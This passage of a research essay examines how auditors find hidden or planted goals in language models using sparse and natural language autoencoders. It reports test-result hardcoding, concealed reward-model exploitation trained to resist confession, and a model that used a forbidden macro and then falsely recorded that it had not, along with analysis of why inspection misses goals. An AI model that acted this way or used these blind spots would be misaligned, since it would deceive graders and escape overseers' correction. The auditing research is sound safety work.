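The agent also failed to recognize the behavior of the model that hardcodes test results. The SAE returned a latent about the format of programming problems, and the agent never asked about hardcoding. The agent also misinterpreted evidence that didn't come from a dictionary. Another model became much peppier as a conversation went on, and the agent read summaries of test conversations that described the rising enthusiasm directly, but it concluded that the model was sycophantic.

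One audited model gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. None of the activation-based tools helped the agent find this, probably because a generic prompt would not activate a latent for the favouritism. The agent succeeded when it had the model write the user's side of conversations. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. The agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. An auditor could run an SAE on prompts obtained this way instead of guessing what triggers the goal.

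### Ranking a planted goal above ordinary features

Even when the goal is active, auditors still have to pick out its latent from many others. Wu and Che try to make this easier by first removing everything that other models also represent.

They begin with a shared dictionary of 65,536 latents, which they call a reference feature atlas. Its encoder reads the activations of four models on the same text and produces one set of latent values, $z_A$. Each model has its own decoder, which rebuilds that model's activations from these shared values. To audit a fifth model, they freeze the shared dictionary and fit a new decoder, $D_*$, on neutral text. If $h_*$ is the fifth model's activation, the residual is

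$$r_* = h_* - D_*\, z_A$$

They then train a second, smaller SAE on this residual. Features that all five models share should mostly end up in the first term of the reconstruction, $D_* z_A$, and anything specific to the audited model should end up in $r_*$.

To test this, Wu and Che planted three goals in Mistral 7B and in Qwen2.5 7B. The goals were to promote a fictional dessert brand, Lunaria Mousse, to argue that Ptolemy's epicycles are correct, and to insert statements of support for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. For each goal, they collected transcripts that showed it and matching transcripts that did not, and ranked latents by how much more active they were on the first group. They also trained an ordinary SAE on each Mistral model and a paired dictionary on each Mistral model together with Llama.

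| Dictionary | Average rank of the planted goal | Activity on goal transcripts relative to controls | Training for each audited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 12 | 9.7 times | 400 million tokens |
| Paired dictionary | 9 | 10.7 times | 400 million tokens |
| Shared dictionary, then residual SAE | 1 | 8.5 times | about 17,000 tokens of transcripts, after fitting $D_*$ |

The activity column gives the median over six top latents. The planted goal ranked first in all six of the residual dictionary's runs, across both Mistral and Qwen. When Wu and Che pushed the model away from the directions of six residual latents while it generated answers, the planted behaviour fell from 100% of answers to none, although the answers sometimes became generic.

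The ordinary SAE did have a relevant latent, ranked 12th, although Wu and Che describe both it and the paired dictionary as failing to recover the goal. Its top latents also distinguished the two groups of transcripts about as sharply as those of the residual dictionary. An auditor who read the first 20 or 30 labels would usually have found the goal. Twelfth is not a bad rank, given that six of the ten latents that mattered most in OpenAI's misaligned GPT-4o were beyond rank 200.

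The dictionaries in this comparison also differ in their training text, not only in whether shared features were removed. The residual SAE was trained on 17,000 tokens from the audit transcripts, about 59% of them from transcripts that showed the planted goal. The other two dictionaries were trained on 400 million tokens. A few hundred transcripts can't supply that many different tokens, so these dictionaries were presumably trained mostly on other text, although Wu and Che don't clearly state which. Training text alone can make a large difference, as it did for the refusal direction in Qwen. Wu and Che attribute the better ranking to the removal of shared features. Training an ordinary SAE on the same 17,000 tokens would test that explanation.

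The method also needs transcripts in which the goal is active. Finding them is the most difficult part of an audit, and the test skipped it. The method can also only identify what is unusual about a model. If all five models had learned to seek their graders' approval, the shared dictionary could reconstruct that feature, so it would not appear in the residual. The feature might still have a latent in the shared dictionary, but nothing would mark it as suspicious. Goals that come from common training methods are the most likely to be shared.

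### A dictionary with the symptoms but not the motive

In the audits so far, the dictionary usually had at least one relevant latent. A possible exception is an experiment on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive, reported in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026).

The model comes from an earlier paper, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). It first learned from invented documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases of reward models. The model then learned to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. For example, it puts chocolate in recipes and avoids telling people to see a doctor. An auditor wins by finding the motive that connects these habits, which is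 to do what the model believes reward models score highly.

Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of four human teams uncovered the motive in the original experiment. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, success in the earlier work depended on access to the model's training data. Bricken and colleagues later gave the task to AI agents, which could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model but failed with one whose training text left out the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that the successful SAE worked mainly as a search engine for incriminating text.

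They therefore trained a new SAE on generic text only, at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. In their reports, the agents cited latents for single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias itself. The SAE did not reliably raise the success rate in any version of the test. Most likely, the model represented the motive but the dictionary had no latent for it, since such a latent would do little to help an SAE reconstruct activations on generic text. An auditor could use this dictionary to find dozens of odd habits without learning why the model had them.

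### Describing activations in words

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues propose to replace the dictionary with text. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two copies of the audited model. The verbalizer takes an activation in place of a word and writes a short description of it. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one under study, reads the description and tries to rebuild the activation. If $V(h)$ is the description and $R$ is the reconstructor, training minimises

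$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(V(h))\rVert_2^2$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a better reconstruction.

This loss doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. When the researchers skipped a preparatory stage in early experiments, some runs ended in garbled text that still gave good reconstructions. They now first train both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 writes of the text before each activation, and they penalise the verbalizer for moving far from that style. NLAs typically explain 30 to 40% of the variance after the preparatory stage and 60 to 80% when finished. The descriptions don't seem to rely on a hidden code, because paraphrasing them or translating them into French hardly worsened the reconstruction.

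The researchers then gave an auditing agent an NLA for the model with the hidden motive. They had trained the NLA, like the SAE, on generic text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports that the agent succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with the NLA and no access to the training data. Without the NLA, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the NLA's descriptions of the activations throughout the answer, and found phrases such as "known reward model biases".

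The NLA helped the agent connect the habits to a motive but did not help it find significantly more habits, and more than four in five attempts still failed. Agents that could search the documents from the model's first stage of training often found the invented study almost at once, and the NLA gave these agents no benefit.

The results also depended on the layer. An NLA trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model mentioned particular biases but never reward models. The feature for reward-model bias also seems to be absent from later layers, so an auditor who inspected only those layers would have missed the motive whatever tool they used.

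The verbalizer may also have succeeded by recalling the Oxford study from its own weights. It began as a copy of the audited model, so it contains what that model learned about the study, and an activation that merely suggested chocolate and recipes may have been enough to trigger the recall. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the training as eliciting the model's latent knowledge. A true description is useful to an auditor whatever its source, but if the verbalizer supplied the motive, the description is weaker evidence that the motive was active when the model wrote the recipe. An auditor could check by using a verbalizer copied from a version of the model that was never trained on the invented documents.

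Activation oracles are trained on questions with known answers, but in an audit they must answer whatever the auditor asks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simply rewording a question could move the scores of oracles they trained by 10% in either direction. An oracle may also produce a plausible answer from the question without relying on the activation, for example when an auditor asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian. An NLA gets no question, so an unexpected detail in its output is stronger evidence about the activation.

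### Which limits of a dictionary remain

An NLA can put several concepts into a sentence and does not need a separate latent for each. It can therefore in principle distinguish "the model wants to please the grader" from "the user is asking about graders". A list of latents leaves the reader to make that distinction, which was Chalmers's objection to dictionaries. The verbalizer can also read an activation in a nonlinear way, so a goal on a curve or surface is no special obstacle. The descriptions named the Oxford study even though the NLA's training text never mentioned the study, so the method depends less on its training text than an SAE does.

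Other limits of SAEs remain because the loss is still squared error. The description leaves 20 to 40% of the variance unexplained, which is no better than many SAEs. A small direction still contributes little to the loss, even if it has a large effect on behaviour. The verbalizer is also limited to fewer than 500 tokens.

The description can also omit a goal that is always active. The reconstructor's last step multiplies its own activation $a$ by a matrix $W$ and adds a fixed vector $b$. If the goal adds roughly the same vector $g$ to every activation, training can include $g$ in $b$, so the description doesn't need to mention the goal. An SAE's decoder bias can include $g$ in the same way.

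Something like absorption could also happen in an NLA. Suppose again that a model seeks its grader's approval on every programming task that has unit tests. Once the reconstructor has learned this, it can add the direction for approval whenever it reads "unit tests". Mentioning approval in the description would then take up space without improving the score. This follows from the loss, but how often it happens is unknown. Like a dictionary, an NLA can show only what is active on the text the auditor chooses. Because it generates about 500 tokens per activation, running it on every token of a long transcript takes too much compute.

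The main new problem is confabulation. The verbalizer's descriptions often contain false claims about the model's input, such as quotes that don't appear in it. Claims about general themes are more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recur at several tokens are more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for recurring themes and check important findings with other methods. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training even as reconstruction improved.

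Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that better reconstruction cannot be expected to fix this. For example, a description might list apologetic words that activate a certain state, such as "sorry", and add that the model is choosing a gentle way to break bad news. The list alone may be enough for the reconstructor to identify the activation. The added remark is meant to explain what the activation does, but the loss rewards it only if it brings the reconstructed vector closer to the original. A false explanation would score equally well if its wording led the reconstructor to the same region of activation space.

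Some of the NLA results fit this argument. Deleting a true claim from a description increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one. But deleting a false claim related to the text also increased the error more than deleting an unrelated false one, so the error depended partly on how closely a claim related to the text, not only on whether it was true. All of these claims were about the text, which anyone can check, rather than the model's reasoning.

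Interventions provide better evidence. In one experiment, a system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in a description of the model's activations, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. It then gave odd numbers more often. Šekrst and Geld accept that the internal state affects the choice but doubt that this shows a belief about the reward, since changing a representation of the instructions would have the same effect. An auditor may not need to settle that. Both interpretations predict that the model will ignore a user when a reward favours a different answer, and the auditor can test this directly.

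Šekrst and Geld's other objection, which is harder to answer, concerns the NLA researchers' advice to treat descriptions as hypotheses and confirm them independently. Auditors of a deployed model have no record of its hidden goals to check the descriptions against. The same problem applies to the labels of SAE latents. It doesn't affect the success rate of 12 to 15%, because the graders knew the motive, but it limits how much auditors can trust a similar description in a real audit. Šekrst and Geld suggest reporting what a description identifies separately from what it explains, and marking the explanation as a hypothesis until an intervention has tested it.

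### How the training recipe affects an audit

Audit results also depend on how researchers planted the goals. AuditBench plants the same 14 behaviours using different training methods. Averaged over tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on models that had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training against confessing.

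Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) point out in *How to Train Your Model Organism* that researchers usually check only whether the planted behaviour appears, though the training that plants it may also damage the rest of the model. One model in an earlier collection had learned to answer questions about buying cars with a single "yes" or "no", and it wrote nothing when asked to explain a decision. An activation-based tool looks more useful than it should if the model can no longer answer an auditor's questions.

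Copies of Llama 3.1 8B were trained to show one of three biases on medical questions: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients. Some learned by imitating biased answers (supervised fine-tuning), and others from pairs of answers in which the biased one was preferred (direct preference optimisation, or DPO). DPO reduced accuracy on general medical questions less. Among the models with the age bias, those trained with DPO kept on average about 88% of the original model's accuracy, and those trained by imitation kept 74%. Averaging a trained model's weights with the original's reduced the loss further.

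An AI auditor then examined 163 models in which the bias was strong enough. It started with ten of each model's answers and could ask more questions. It could also use an SAE, the Jacobian lens (which turns activations into related words), or steering towards honesty. A judge graded the auditor's description of the bias from 1 to 5.

The auditor's performance depended heavily on the kind of bias, and was best on race and worst on age. All three tools helped on race, but steering lowered the score for age by 0.21 points. In one audit for age bias, a steered answer included a made-up lithium prescription, and the auditor spent a whole run investigating a link between bipolar disorder and lithium without testing whether the patient's age mattered.

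When models gave the biased answer, their written reasoning used the patient's race 79% of the time, gender 44% and age only 9%. The audits of age bias may therefore have failed at the earliest step, because training rewarded only the choice of answer and may have taught the model to choose aggressive treatment for young patients without representing that rule. The evidence doesn't settle this, since a model could also represent the rule without writing about it. The auditor may also have stopped too early, since without the tools it used an average of only 3.4 of its 15 turns.

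Wang and colleagues also tested whether less damaged models are easier to audit, and the results were mixed. Among models biased by race, the Jacobian lens produced more relevant words for those with better medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49), but among models biased by gender, it produced fewer for those with better chat quality (−0.40). For audits with the SAE, none of the 15 correlations remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Some other effect of the training might also explain the correlations. They give an auditor no simple rule for adjusting a success rate on planted goals to fit an ordinary model.

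### How closely planted goals resemble natural ones

Planted goals are probably easier to find in some ways than goals that arise in ordinary training. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour has concepts and words for it. For the model with the hidden motive, these documents included a fictional paper that named and catalogued the biases it exploits. If ordinary training taught a model to exploit its graders, its training documents might never have described the habit, and the model might have no convenient phrase for a verbalizer to produce. In AuditBench, the tools that helped on models trained with documents helped much less on models trained with demonstrations, which fits this concern.

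Minder and colleagues found that narrow training can also leave a trace in activations on unrelated text, but it doesn't always. Wang and colleagues looked for such traces in their medical models by decoding the average change in activations into words, and at most about 1% of the words related to the planted bias. In some small models trained on invented documents about baking cakes, the share was about a quarter. Planted goals therefore differ in how visible a trace they leave, and some may be no more visible than natural ones.

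In other ways, planted goals may be harder to find than natural ones. The AuditBench models were trained to deny their behaviour, which may not be true of a model with a natural goal. The SAE in that study was also trained before the behaviour was planted, whereas a developer can train a dictionary on the model it wants to audit.

Many planted behaviours are not goals. Flattering every user or hardcoding test results could be a simple habit, and a dictionary hasn't failed if it lacks a latent for an aim the model doesn't represent. The motive in the Haiku model is closer to what auditors worry about, because one aim explains dozens of different behaviours. The SAE trained on generic text also did worst on this motive. However, this result comes from a single model, and the aim came from documents that stated it explicitly.

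Some failures should carry over to natural goals better than the success rates do. A latent for favouritism towards certain users will not activate on generic prompts, however the model acquired the favouritism. An auditing agent that overlooks a clue about planted cheating would probably overlook the same clue about cheating learned in ordinary training. Success rates such as 8 in 16 or 15% depend on the behaviour, the training used to plant it and the auditor.

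A few findings concern behaviour that nobody planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions mentioned the user's supposed native language well before the answer began, which led researchers to faulty training examples with translated questions and untranslated answers. Claude Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to, then added a variable to its script stating that it had not used one. The NLA described this as a way to mislead a grader. Wu and Che's residual dictionary found latents in the ordinary Qwen model for emergency powers and for putting public order before individual rights. When they suppressed these latents, Qwen framed 42% of its answers on social issues in terms of law and order, down from 100%.

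These cases show that inspection can reveal things that ordinary training produced. Only the language switching had a confirmed cause, and none of the cases establishes a goal that guides a model across many situations. The cases are also all successes, and nobody has a list of the natural goals that the same inspections missed.

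## How far inspection can widen the set of candidate goals

When nobody has planted a goal in the model, auditors have no known answer to check their conclusions against. They test a candidate set, which is the set of goal hypotheses they are considering. If the model's real goal isn't in the set, they can rule out every candidate but one and still be wrong about the last one. A list of features can add candidates nobody had thought of, but using it to show that the model has no other goal is much harder.

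### Goals nobody has thought of

In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher P. Kyle Stanford called this difficulty, as it arises in science, the problem of unconceived alternatives. Scientists often list the competing theories, refute all but one and accept the survivor. This is reliable only if the list includes all the plausible theories, and Stanford argues that such lists usually haven't. Ruhmkorff retells one of Stanford's examples in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (2011). Darwin thought that parents' features directly caused the similar features of their offspring, and never considered that the genetic material might be a common cause of both.

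Kyle Stanford's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, gives a longer series of cases, from Aristotle's mechanics through Descartes's and Newton's to today's. At each earlier stage, the evidence also supported a later theory that nobody had yet conceived. Stanford infers that today's best theories probably also have rivals that nobody has conceived.

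Auditors also reason by elimination. Suppose a model keeps agreeing with its users, and an auditor designs a test to distinguish two explanations: its goal is to win their approval, or it is merely copying polite text. If the model's actual goal is to keep the conversation going, the test may favour the approval explanation only because it is closer to the truth than copying.

Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith replied to Stanford that individual scientists may miss alternative theories that science as a whole finds. Stanford's main cases concern three biologists over about 25 years, when the scientific community was small, and other scientists found the missing theories fairly soon afterwards. Ruhmkorff adds that people can be bad at noticing alternatives even when there are few of them, so past failures to notice alternatives don't show that there are always more to find. Stanford's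 cases are also theories that scientists later replaced, so each was bound to have an alternative. If plausible alternatives are scarce, past mistakes are a reason for optimism, because fewer remain to be made.

The reply helps auditors less than it helps scientists, because auditors may have only weeks before a model's release, and an alternative that someone thinks of ten years later comes too late. Auditors can share their findings, so that a goal found in one model becomes a candidate for the next. But nobody knows whether a given model has only a few plausible goals. Training narrows the possibilities somewhat by discouraging goals that lead to bad answers, but many goals could lead to the same good answers.

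When researchers plant a goal in a model, they can count how often auditors fail to think of it. The history of science can't provide this kind of evidence. Ruhmkorff points out that defenders of science have no case in which scientists had certainly considered every alternative. Still, researchers can only plant goals they have thought of, so these tests can't cover goals that nobody has conceived.

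Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, accepts that scientists overlook alternatives but still defends part of their knowledge. On this view, people can trust the parts of a theory that involve detailed causal knowledge. Physicists have held very different theories of the electron, but they all believed in negative charge and could systematically manipulate things that have it. Steering gives auditors some knowledge of this kind. Any correct account of GPT-4o's misalignment has to fit the fact that adding the toxic persona direction made the model malicious. An auditor can rely on that fact while still unsure what other goals the model has.

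### What a list of features adds

Inspecting a latent can add a goal to the candidate set, but only if someone recognises the goal and can put it into words. This is easiest when the concept is familiar and the auditor just didn't expect to find it in the model. For example, an auditor of the Claude Haiku model with the hidden motive would be unlikely to check whether it puts chocolate in recipes, but could easily understand a latent for chocolate.

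If a goal combines familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, the list may show only the separate ideas. If people have no concept for the goal, a latent could match the model's representation exactly while the passages that activate it most strongly look unrelated. A label may be bad at predicting when its latent fires, either because the latent is meaningless or because nobody has a word for what it represents. An auditor who discards every badly labelled latent therefore discards any meaningful ones along with the meaningless ones.

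If the misbehaviour is already known, an auditor can avoid this problem by steering with the latents before reading any labels, as the OpenAI team did. A latent with a strong effect then stays on the list even if its examples make no sense, and the auditor can describe it by how it changes the model's answers.

*Intercepting the Kangaroo* (2026) gives a simple example of how new hypotheses can help a search. A script had to learn the words of an invented language by seeing which words went with which scenes. Two of the words had meanings that the script's hypotheses couldn't express. One of them, "nur", meant that the scene had more objects than the one before. On its own, the script learned neither word in any of 30 runs. The researchers then had a language model propose new hypotheses for the script to test. With the best version of the prompt and the code that read the model's replies,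 the success rate for "nur" was 90%. With two earlier versions and the same language model, it was 30% and 0%.

An auditor could use a feature list in the same way, as a source of hypotheses to test. The experiment also suggests that success can depend heavily on small details of how people use the hypotheses. It doesn't cover truly alien concepts, since "nur" combines counting and comparison, both of which any language model already has.

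### The case for discovery

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-developed case for using SAEs this way. It argues that the disappointing results for SAEs concern tasks in which the researcher names a concept in advance. In one evaluation with 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers trained on SAE latents did no better than classifiers trained on the original activations. In another, prompting and fine-tuning steered models better than SAEs did. Peng and colleagues find the classification result unsurprising, because an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activation.

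In other tasks, the concept a latent represents is itself the answer. Researchers trained an SAE on news headlines, selected the latents that best predicted how many readers clicked, and turned the labels of those latents into hypotheses about what attracts clicks. More of these hypotheses were statistically significant than those from other methods, such as prompting a language model directly, and human raters found them more helpful. Anthropic researchers studied a Claude model that had just written the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it". A latent for "rabbit" was already active, and the model ended the second line with that word. Experiments that changed the model's activations confirmed that it had planned the rhyme.

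A third example, closer to an auditor's concerns, comes from Movva and colleagues, who looked for latents that predict which of two model answers people prefer, in data that developers use to train models. People chose toxic answers unusually often and tended to reject answers that emphasised environmental sustainability. Findings like these could suggest candidate goals before anyone inspects the trained model, because training on such data would reward a model for following the same preferences.

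Peng and colleagues use "unknown" in a modest sense. For example, a researcher may understand the concept of surprise and still not know that surprising headlines get more clicks. Most goals that an SAE adds to a candidate set will probably be unknown in this sense, and only some of them would be unconceived in Stanford's sense.

Their main argument is that unreliable latents can still be useful for discovery. A latent that misses half of the relevant cases is a poor detector, but it can still suggest a concept, which researchers can then look for directly in the data without the latent. Suppose a search suggests 20 goals, of which one is real, and misses three other real goals. The auditor has to run 20 tests but learns of a real goal that nobody had listed. Finding that one goal makes the search useful, so incomplete coverage doesn't defeat the case for using SAEs.

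The argument works best when there is something to predict, such as clicks or preferences, because the prediction task narrows thousands of latents to a few. An auditor can narrow them in a similar way after noticing an odd behaviour or by comparing two versions of a model. Without either, the auditor may have to search the whole list, and false leads take up time, as they did for the agent in AuditBench. The examples from Peng and colleagues also don't include a hidden goal.

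### What finding nothing is worth

To rule a goal out, an auditor needs to know how likely the search was to find it. All the numbers in the following calculation are illustrative. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the model represents the goal at the inspected layer, a 70% chance that the dictionary then has a latent for it, an 80% chance that the latent fires on the chosen prompts, and a 60% chance that someone reads the latent and recognises the goal. The detection rate is

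$$d = 0.9 \times 0.7 \times 0.8 \times 0.6 \approx 0.30$$

A dictionary that always had the right latent would raise this only to 0.43, because the other three steps can still fail.

If $\pi$ is the probability of the goal before the search, and the search never raises a false alarm, the probability after finding nothing is

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d) + (1-\pi)}$$

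The table starts from a 10% probability that the model has the goal.

| Searches that found nothing | Probability of the goal afterwards |
|---|---|
| One, with a detection rate of 0.30 | 7.2% |
| Two independent searches at 0.30 | 5.2% |
| Two searches at 0.30 with identical gaps | 7.2% |
| Seven independent searches at 0.30 | 0.9% |
| One, with a detection rate of 0.90 | 1.1% |

If a search has a 0.30 chance of finding a goal that is present, finding nothing should barely change an auditor's mind. Seven such searches, all independent, are needed to do better than one search with a 0.90 chance. A second search that misses exactly the same goals as the first adds nothing.

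The calculation also assumes that the auditor tests every lead well enough to dismiss the false ones. If the auditor wrongly reports the goal in 20% of models that don't have it, finding nothing in a model lowers the probability that it has the goal only from 10% to 8.9%. At 30%, the auditor reports the goal equally often whether or not the model has it, so the probability stays at 10%.

Philosophers have reached a similar result about scientific theories. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2013), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, ask when failure to find an alternative to a theory supports it. In a later summary, Dawid and colleagues conclude that such failure can support a theory, but that the support may be negligible and its size depends on more than the failure itself. In an audit, the detection rate is much of the additional information needed to judge that support.

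Auditors can estimate that rate with planted goals, but the estimate applies only to similar goals. Auditors who find a planted preference for cats 30% of the time would still know little about their chances of finding a goal that acts only during a training run. Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, argues more broadly that researchers who study a model's internals lack a ground truth to compare their results with, and have trouble proving that deception is absent. Nanda still considers such methods valuable as one of several layers of defence.

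### Searches that share their gaps

Real searches usually fall between fully independent and identical. Suppose a third of possible goals are easy to find, so each search finds them 90% of the time, and no search finds the rest. The average detection rate is again 0.30, and one search that finds nothing lowers the probability of a goal from 10% to 7.2%. But more searches of the same kind can never lower it below 6.9%, whereas ten independent searches, each with a detection rate of 0.30, would lower it to 0.3% if they all found nothing.

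Changing the random seed or the width removes some gaps, but the dictionaries usually still share a training loss, training text and layer, so they may miss the same things. Two auditors may also fail to recognise the same unfamiliar goal, even if their dictionaries have nothing in common.

### Estimating what two searches missed

Auditors might hope to estimate how much they have missed by comparing their lists. Biologists do something similar with capture–recapture. They catch and tag some animals, release them, and later catch a second group. The proportion of tagged animals in the second group should be close to the proportion of the whole population that they tagged. As *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains, if the two groups have $n_1$ and $n_2$ members, with $n_{12}$ in common, the total $N$ satisfies $n_1/N \approx n_{12}/n_2$. This gives the estimate

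$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{n_{12}}$$

Suppose two auditors work separately and list features that might bear on a model's goals. One lists 40 and the other 50, with 20 on both lists. The first auditor found 20 of the second's 50 features, or 40%. If that auditor also found 40% of all such features, the total is

$$\hat N = \frac{40 \times 50}{20} = 100$$

The two lists contain 70 different features, so about 30 would remain to be found.

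This estimate is too low if the auditors tend to miss the same features. Suppose the true total is 200, but neither auditor can find 100 of the features because nothing in the dictionaries' training text activates them. Of the other 100, one auditor finds 40 and the other finds 50, with 20 in common. These counts are the same as before, so the estimate is still 100.

More generally, let $a$ and $b$ be a feature's chances of appearing on the first and second lists, with averages $\bar a$ and $\bar b$. If each auditor's luck is separate once these chances are fixed, the estimate comes out at roughly

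$$\hat N \approx \frac{N}{1 + \mathrm{Cov}(a,b)/(\bar a\,\bar b)}$$

The estimate is too low when the features that are hard for one auditor are also hard for the other, because the covariance is then positive. It is too high if the auditors divide the work between them, which makes the covariance negative.

False entries also push the estimate up, as *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) explains. If 10 of the second auditor's 50 entries are latents that match nothing in the model, and the first auditor didn't list them, the estimate should have been $40 \times 40/20 = 80$. This can happen because latents with nearly random directions can get convincing labels. When the lists come from different dictionaries, a loose rule for matching latents makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

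More lists help only up to a point. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, because checking whether two depend on each other requires a third. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections*, which tests the method for estimating how many faults remain in software, reports that with fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough and the estimates were substantially too low. But a third dictionary trained on the same text could miss the same things as the first two. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) explains that any estimate needs an untestable assumption about how the things on the lists relate to those on none of them, since models that fit the lists identically can give arbitrarily different totals.

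Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, measured how much shared gaps matter when the true total is known. The experiment replayed the actions of AI agents while parts of the logging system failed, and a separate ledger counted every action. One estimate combined two kinds of activity log with a record of what the agents had changed by the end. Theodoro excluded 23 of the 300 runs because of data problems. In the remaining 277, the estimate's 95% interval contained the true count 269 times. Without the record of changes, the interval contained it only 10 times.

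The method can also fail without visible signs. In simulations, Theodoro made the logs lose a fifth more of the actions that left no trace in the final record. The intervals then contained the true count only 19% of the time but were barely wider than before. Theodoro concludes that people have to check the design of the logging, because the problem doesn't show in the estimate.

The record of changes helped because it didn't depend on the components that were failing. An auditor with one dictionary would therefore probably learn more from a different kind of evidence, such as varied behavioural tests or a search of the training data, than from a second dictionary trained on the same text. Even a sound estimate covers only what this search method could still find, and *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) gives a similar caution about a related estimate. The estimate also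 counts features rather than goals, and one goal may involve many features.

### Do the misses fall on the goals that matter most?

Treating the table's searches as independent means assuming that misses are a matter of luck. There are some reasons to think that many are, or at least that the most important goals are easier to find than most. Goals that guide many of a model's choices are often active. A dangerous goal is also likely to involve ideas such as people, secrecy or control, which are common in ordinary text and so tend to have latents. Auditors can choose prompts for the harms they fear most, which raises the detection rate for those.

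The worst goals may affect behavior only in rare situations that an auditor doesn't think to create, or through signals too weak for the dictionary to learn a latent for them. Auditors may also be less familiar with goals that ordinary training produced by accident than with those researchers plant.

Removing the goals that auditors find also changes which kinds of goals remain. Suppose 100 models have a hidden goal, a search with a detection rate of 0.30 finds 30 of them, and the developers remove those goals, leaving 70 models whose goals the search missed. Repeating the search would find about 21 more if the misses were random, but none if they were systematic. As developers repeat the same search and remove what it finds, a growing share of the remaining goals will be ones it can't detect.

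Both kinds of miss probably occur. The random ones are easier to reduce, by training dictionaries with more seeds or having more people read the labels. The remaining misses should fall mainly on goals that are rare in the training text, absent from the chosen prompts, or hard to recognise. A plan to sabotage a training run would fit this description well, though the goals that fit it aren't always the most harmful. An auditor trying to rule out such a plan shouldn't rely on an average detection rate measured on ordinary planted goals.

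### What an audit should disclose

A report that an audit found no unwanted goals is hard to interpret unless readers can judge what the search could have found. They need at least the following details:

| Subject | What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | The model version it learned from, its design, L0, number of live latents and number of seeds | Old, narrow or very sparse dictionaries miss different things |
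| Text | The kind and amount of training text, and the prompts the auditors examined | A latent needs examples to learn from and a prompt on which to fire |
| Layer | Which layers and which tokens the auditors inspected | The model may represent the goal elsewhere |
| Residual | Unexplained variance on the audit's own prompts, and how replacing activations with reconstructions changes behaviour | A small residual can still contain something important |
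| Reading | How auditors ranked and filtered latents, how many they read, and who or what wrote the labels | A relevant latent may have been on the list without anyone noticing it |

The residual needs to be measured by both its variance and its effect on behaviour, because the first can't be converted into the second. Shi and colleagues recommend reporting the two separately. The measurements should also use the audit's own prompts, since a dictionary that does well on web text may do much worse on agent transcripts.

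Auditors should also report a detection rate for each kind of goal they want to exclude, measured by running the same procedure on models with planted goals of that kind. If nobody has measured that rate, they should say so. If they ran several searches, they should list what the searches had in common.

A useful conclusion might then read: "We found no sign that the model favours its developer's employees. We examined layer 20 on 2,000 conversations, 300 of them with users who said they were employees. The same search found this favouritism in 6 of 20 models trained to have it." A reader can put the detection rate of 0.30 into the formula and see that the search rules out very little. The reader can also see that the auditors didn't test goals that act only in agentic tasks.
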